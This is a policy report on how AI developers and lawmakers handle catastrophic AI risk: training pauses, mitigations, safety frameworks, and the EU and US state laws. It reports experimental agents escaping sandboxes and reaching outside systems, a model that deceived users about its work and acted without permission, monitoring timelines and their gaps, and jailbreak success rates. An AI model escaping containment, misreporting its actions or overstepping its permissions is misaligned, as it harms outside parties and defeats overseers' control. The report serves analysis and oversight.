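OpenAI paused twice in 2026. The first pause, after the Hugging Face break-in, lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made or began in those weeks. The company strengthened the barriers around any software that runs code written by a model, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and cut back standing permissions. It had not previously monitored every run in which a model could use tools, but it now required monitoring for all such training and testing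 of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI described the cost as "great" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a leading model. The delay to its research probably cost more.

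In September experimental models escaped again by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) quoted it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

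In both cases the findings changed the design of the training environment, so the pauses did more than postpone a product. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run less than a month before the second escape, presumably believing that its precautions were adequate. Also, only OpenAI can judge whether it has met the condition "when we are confident". Others could check a condition such as "when an outside team has failed to break out for two weeks".

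Other companies can do the same without a public emergency. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some of its advanced training.

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove material that teaches a dangerous ability from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out material about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

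This protection remains even if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so an agent that can search the internet may find what was left out of its training data. These models were also tiny by frontier standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge.

The developer also has to decide what data to exclude before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. If it discovers a problem afterwards, it has to change the data and train again from the start. The amount of useful knowledge lost varies by field. Few customers need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, but a model trained without examples of attacks on computer networks will not be much help in defending against them.

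#### Changing what training rewards

In post-training, developers can reward a model for refusing dangerous requests, staying within its instructions and honestly reporting what it did. OpenAI trained Astra this way after concluding that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. On a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

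An attacker can try more than once. If each of five different tricks had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be

**1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36 per cent**

The same calculation gives 93 per cent for Sol. Real tricks are not independent, but the example shows why OpenAI adds other layers, including detectors that work across several conversations and stricter model behaviour for accounts it considers risky.

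The main drawback is that models also refuse legitimate work, such as a hospital's request to test its own defences. The effects of training are also hard to confine. A developer that rewards persistence because customers want an agent that finishes the job may get one that doesn't stop when it should, a problem GPT-6.1 Astra had.

### Changing what surrounds the model

#### Limiting autonomy and tools

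A model without internet access can't attack anyone online. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Safety research moved to the new environments first, and a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move in mid-August.

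The second escape led to a simpler rule. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access for all frontier-model training. This is a clear design change, and an outsider could verify it more easily than a claim about the model's character. The ban may make training less realistic, because the model has to learn from copies of websites and simulated services.

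Such limits are a bigger drawback in a finished product, because customers pay for agents that can act. OpenAI chose a partial limit for Astra. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, the system may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, a flagged action stops the task.

#### Adding safeguards

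OpenAI expanded monitoring more than any other safeguard. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, the events that led up to them and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

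Together these limits allow up to an hour, which may be too long. Software that one of Anthropic's models published during a test reached 15 real systems in about an hour. A monitor that can stop actions automatically is faster, and OpenAI uses one in its products, but it also interrupts more harmless work. OpenAI warned that the checks might halt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, particularly long ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

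Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models, though this varies a great deal between workloads. Unlike most estimates of the resources safety requires, this one comes from a system in use, so legislators considering a monitoring duty could use it as a starting point.

### Changing who gets the model, and when

#### Restricting access

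Some abilities can be dangerous or valuable depending on who uses them. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Amodei writes that the model showed that frontier AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity", with possible disruption to banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic limited the release because of this finding but deliberately kept the model's ability to find security flaws, so that defenders could repair them before attackers had anything comparable.

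Anthropic later turned this into a product range. According to its November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The finding changed the design of the product but not the underlying model, so a thief who took the weights would presumably get the model without Fable's protections.

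OpenAI similarly offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In such schemes, the company decides who counts as a defender. A large bank will probably qualify, but a small hospital that faces many of the same attackers may have nobody who knows how to apply.

#### Delaying or shelving a model

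Delaying a release gives the developer time to test and fix the model, and is most valuable before an irreversible step such as publishing the model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was also more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

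Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont described the release as delayed, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it and would work on the safety of future models instead.

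Consistent with Zeff's description, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 and did not publish a repaired version under the same name. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The finding therefore changed only the release of GPT-6.1, though it may have changed the design of its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, has a section on "blocker deception", so the company tested for at least one form of dishonesty. The test alone doesn't show that September's finding changed the training. A company that shelves a model could settle such questions by publishing the scores the model failed on, next to its successor's scores on the same tests.

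Shelving a release also doesn't stop internal deployment. Unless the decision covers employees too, they can keep using a model that isn't honest enough for customers, possibly to write the code for the next model.

### The hospital example, continued

The invented analysis of attacks on hospitals ended with an estimate of 0.1 successful attacks a year, ten times the team's limit of 0.01. Suppose that the team can make two changes. A better filter on requests would fail in 2 per cent of attempts instead of 10 per cent. Removing dangerous material from the training data would reduce the share of cases in which the model's help is enough, from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. (These figures are invented too.)

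**Better filter: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02 attacks a year**

**Filtered data: 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025 attacks a year**

**Both: 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.005 attacks a year**

The better filter looks slightly more effective, and the team could install it without training a new model. But it gives no protection once the weights are stolen.

| Design | Attacks a year, weights secure | Attacks a year, weights stolen |
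|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1 |
| Better filter | 0.02 | 1 |
| Filtered training data | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Whether the filter or the data is the better choice depends on how likely a theft is. Let t be the chance that attackers have the weights in a given year. The two options are equally good when

**0.02 × (1 − t) + 1 × t = 0.025 × (1 − t) + 0.25 × t, so t ≈ 0.7 per cent**

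Above that chance of theft, filtering the data is better than using the better filter. If the chance of theft is 5 per cent a year, the expected number of attacks a year is about 0.07 with the better filter and 0.04 with filtered data. With both changes it is 0.017, which is still over the limit. To meet the limit, the company would have to make both changes and keep the chance of theft below about 2 per cent a year, so the finding about hospitals also leads to a requirement for the people who protect the weights.

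The estimate of 0.005 for both changes with secure weights is still uncertain. If the error is 6.7-fold in either direction, as in the original analysis, the true figure could be as high as 0.034. Restricting access might bring the upper end within the limit. If vetting customers cut attempts from 1,000 a year to 200, the central estimate would fall to 0.001 and the upper end to about 0.007. This assumes that people who pass the vetting are no more skilled than those it stops, which is doubtful.

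A sensible decision might be to install the better filter and vet customers now, and to filter the data for the next model. The manager who approves the release should then record the risk of theft as a residual risk, because neither the better filter nor the vetting reduces it for the current model.

### Thresholds and promises made in advance

Managers make design and release decisions when a model is nearly ready, competitors are close and a delay is expensive. Capability thresholds are meant to let developers settle part of these decisions earlier. The three best-known frontier developers all have safety frameworks built on this idea.

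#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, as Astra did, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.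 Guided by experts' tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer.

On 7 August, before this evidence was complete, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, applied its strictest security rules, and delayed parts of the model's development. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a threshold changing how a company built a model as well as how it released it.

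OpenAI's framework did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the document. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the company's strictest promises depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

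#### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests for signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, and reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. For models that reach the highest levels of ability to automate AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal deployment, which release reviews alone would not cover.

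Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets one threshold for models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons and a higher one for models that could help them make new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and judged in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The company explains such judgements in system cards and risk reports, including the August report that METR reviewed.

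A threshold works only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had already passed its warning level for automated research show how hard this can be to judge. The developer also usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can change the consequences of crossing the threshold.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

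Anthropic had committed to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to control them. It removed that commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, even if the company's own model was dangerous. If one developer stops to put safety measures in place while the others continue, less careful companies take the lead. The developer that stopped loses revenue and researchers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry behaves.

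The argument is reasonable, but every frontier developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. It also leaves little of the original promise, since Anthropic must have known in 2023 that its rivals might not pause. Such a commitment is useful mainly because it binds the company when stopping would hurt. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the removal of the commitment and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

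The events of that summer count partly against Anthropic's reasoning. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice, without knowing whether its rivals would do the same, and still released two generations of Astra by mid-November. A single company can evidently withstand short pauses. But OpenAI stopped for weeks, to solve problems it thought it could solve. The commitment Anthropic gave up might have required a pause of many months, and nobody has tested whether a frontier developer could survive one that long.

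In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a temporary pause of its own, even though it had removed its written promise to pause. Without that promise, outsiders could no longer cite a written commitment when asking why Anthropic had not stopped sooner or for longer.

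## Laws that already require risk assessment: the European Union and three US states

Anthropic could remove its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now made parts of the developers' safety frameworks compulsory. All four require the largest developers to assess severe risks, but only the European rules require a developer to hold back a model if the assessment's result is bad.

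### Both approaches in one European law

The EU's AI Act regulates both the use and the development of AI, and both sets of rules involve risk assessment. For high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, Article 9 requires the provider to identify and estimate foreseeable risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must first reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against the remaining risk and tell the deployer about any that the safeguards don't remove. Some deployers, including public authorities and banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system.

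Companies do not have to do any of this yet. This part of the Act most plainly requires design changes, and it also has the latest deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation that took effect in July, moved the deadline for uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts, it moved the deadline from August 2027 to August 2028.

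The duties on general-purpose models depend on Article 51, which sets out when a model carries "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so the rules can cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will, so notice may arrive before training ends.

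Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of selling or using the model, and any that "may stem from the development" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

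### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

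#### When assessment is due

A signatory must first complete a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.

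Assessment then happens at two levels. Throughout the model's life, the developer runs lighter tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or widening access. It also carries out a full assessment at least once before putting the model on the market, and must repeat it if something seriously undermines the earlier conclusion, such as a near miss or access to new tools.

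A developer can therefore complete most of training with only the lighter tests, unless the results show that more testing is needed. The 2026 break-ins happened in that period. An automated test of a model's abilities would probably not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were communicating with each other, or that Anthropic's contractor had left an internet connection open.

#### How the developer judges the risk

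The full assessment follows much the same steps as a risk analysis in other industries. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer can express its estimate of each risk as a probability distribution or just a single word, such as "moderate".

The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing it with its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The developer must also justify how using them keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. There is no common limit like aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply.

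#### What a bad result changes

A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, it must add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

The Code lets the developer decide which part of the design to change, as long as the safeguards are "appropriate". Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests, checking inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted customers. In the invented hospital example, the company could install the better filter and leave the training data alone if it could show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, because their safeguards must suit the way the model is released and withstand attempts to defeat them.

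Samwald and colleagues also address who owns a risk. A company meets the Code's requirement if, among other things, it gives ownership to the executives who run the risky activity, such as the head of research, and has a different executive monitor their work. Unlike the head of security in the hospital example, a head of research can change the next training run.

#### What the regulator and the public see

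The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation, and who influenced the decision. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let a reviewer check whether the developer's summary matches what the model did, and the AI Office can ask for more.

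However, the developer does not have to observe a waiting period or get the AI Office's approval of the report before launch. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends the main reasons first, so officials might not read the complete argument until three weeks after the public has started using the model. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

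The public may see much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions: the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can test frontier models.

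#### Incident deadlines

The time a developer has to report a serious incident depends on the harm.

| Harm involving the model | First report due after the developer learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

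The five-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agent had reached the Australian Medicare portal. If the Code had covered that case, the five days would have started only then, and they would still have ended weeks before OpenAI told the Australian agency. However, the Code requires reports only to regulators and sets no deadline for telling the victim.

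### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Until 2 August 2026 it could only talk to companies informally. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can now demand documents, examine a model, require changes, and in serious cases have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of €900 million.

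Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, which is few for this work. The staff depend heavily on what developers tell them, so the quality of the Model Reports matters more than the size of the fines.

As its first formal step, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins, but the office judged these insufficient, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In the requests, the office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

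By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc reports. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU.

Taking a model off the European market would do little about harm during testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, argues that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He would rather regulators specify what they may require, such as no internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its second escape, so the measure is evidently practical.

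### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for such work from the definition of a general-purpose model, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a break-in during an internal test.

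Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. Such a law does not easily cover a model that has never been on the market, even if the model has already damaged somebody's computers.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this, since it lists development as a source of risk. A duty to assess that risk would achieve little if it began only after development ended.

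Two other arguments support the Commission. First, its guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so an experimental version may be covered if a product from that run is already on sale. Second, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A frontier model that writes a company's own software might therefore fall under the Act before any customer has used it. However, this rule comes from a recital, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding.

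Another possible but weaker argument is that an agent that gets onto the internet falls under "testing in real-world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval beforehand. An accident in a computing cluster does not fit that description.

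The hardest case is a model that the developer never sells, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI built it from the same pre-training run as one of its products, the Commission has a good argument. If it came from a separate run, the argument is much weaker. The outcome could therefore depend on a technical detail that only OpenAI can supply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

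Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers will probably contest that. The uncertainty also gives companies a reason to keep their riskiest experiments in models they never release. The EU could fix this by attaching the duties to the developer, so that any company with a systemic-risk model on the market would have to assess its unreleased models too.

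### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states already place these duties on the developer. California's SB 53, written by the senator behind the vetoed SB 1047, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Legislators then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its framework and audit duties start a year later. Congress could still override the state laws before then.

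GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as apparently coordinated. California's law is mainly about transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits.

#### Who is covered, and for what

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a Californian court would not have to decide whether an escaped prototype had ever been on the market. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law uses the same revenue figure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and so does New York's.

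The state laws cover far fewer harms than the AI Act does. California defines a "catastrophic risk" as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident to which the model contributes in a specified way. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists the ways specified in the Illinois law as help with weapons, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control. Developers do not have to assess discrimination or a series of small break-ins.

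#### What the developer must publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, how it protects model weights, and who in the company is responsible. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The summaries can leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. New York and Illinois have copied most of these requirements.

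SB 53 explicitly requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the office cannot order the developer to act on the findings. On internal use, California requires more than the Code of Practice, whose main report is due only when a model goes on the market.

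#### Incidents

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York. The New York deadline is shorter than most of those in the European Code, but how a law defines an incident matters more than the deadline it sets.

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents did get round restrictions, but lawyers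 could dispute whether that was deception and whether the test was designed to elicit it. The best-known AI accident of 2026 therefore might not have been reportable in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Under the European Code, a serious cyberattack is reportable in itself.

#### Audits and penalties

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent third party to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's bill once had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

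The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good, so a company that promises little will pass easily. The audit can still find real failures. An auditor who tested Anthropic's filter against chemical and biological misuse, rather than only reading the company's documents, might have found its eleven-month gap sooner.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois also sets a separate maximum for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year would take in $1 million in about 18 minutes, and the largest European fine would equal 11 days of its revenue. Bad publicity will probably deter such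 a company more than the American penalties do.

All three states also protect employees who report safety concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels in the Illinois law. These channels may be more useful than the fines, because an employee can see when a company's published summary leaves out something important.

### Who can act on a bad result

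| Law | Stage | Assessor | Who sees the result | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Lighter tests from pre-training onwards (the reach before release is disputed); full assessment before release | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | AI Office in full; public in summary, if at all | Developer must stop if the risk is unacceptable; Commission can restrict or recall the model in the EU |
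| California SB 53 | Release and internal use | Developer; outside evaluators optional | Public in summary; emergency office for internal use | Developer only |
| New York RAISE Act | Release and internal use, from 2027 | Developer; outside evaluators optional | Public in summary; state oversight office | Developer only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Release and internal use, mostly from 2028 | Developer; independent auditor checks compliance | Public in summary; auditor sees compliance records | Developer only |

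Of the four laws, only the European one requires developers to change something in response to what a risk assessment finds. Its weakness is that the developer sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and chooses the remedy. A company that sets lenient tiers might never find a risk unacceptable, and 36 officials would have to notice this and prove the company wrong.

The state laws mostly require disclosure. Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because it leaves the public and others to judge what the developer discloses and gives the state no power to call a model good or bad. New York came closest to going further. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten act does not include that ban.

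Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it has published and forbids false or misleading statements about doing so. If the framework promises to delay a model that crosses a threshold, the developer breaks the law by releasing it. A voluntary promise is therefore legally binding while it remains in the framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A Californian company could therefore lawfully drop a commitment to pause. Because published promises are binding, developers also have a reason to make fewer specific ones.

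### Early evidence on compliance

In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity ability, and the group said the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The state would have to prove which interpretation was right before it could collect a fine of $1 million.

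OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as Herbosch notes. But it filed no formal report on an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a report and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

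The Commission could settle that point without new legislation by publishing examples of incidents that developers must report. An escape that reaches an outside organisation's systems would be a sensible first example. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a test, so at least three frontier developers would already have had such an incident to report.

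## Voluntary commitments or a binding statute: the choice before the US Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires American developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The White House relies on voluntary promises, while members of Congress have proposed laws ranging from compulsory testing to a ban on superintelligence. The proposals differ most in what happens after someone finds a model too dangerous.

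### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the Accord on Super Intelligence in September agreed to four layers of checks, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board. Each layer can catch what the one before it missed. If engineers left a test environment connected to the internet, an internal auditor might notice. If not, an external auditor might, and the directors could then ask why the earlier checks had missed it.

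But the company makes every decision. Its directors can release a model even after a bad audit, and no agency can penalise them for it. The Accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it.

According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the administration has asked Congress to promote innovation without creating new regulatory bodies and to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. An accord has advantages over a statute, because the companies could start at once and change their tests as models change, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law.

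Basu summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Anthropic signed the Accord, but Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

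Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. To do that, officials would have to decide what counts as an audit, who is independent enough to conduct one, and what a company must do if it fails.

### Compulsory access without a veto

The government's testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary too, and its rules are secret. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others urged President Trump to publish them. Until he does, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what counts as a bad result.

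Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed an AI Safety Board bill that would require developers to give access to a new model 45 days before release and would set deadlines for reporting incidents. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to this one. Warner promised to keep trying, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

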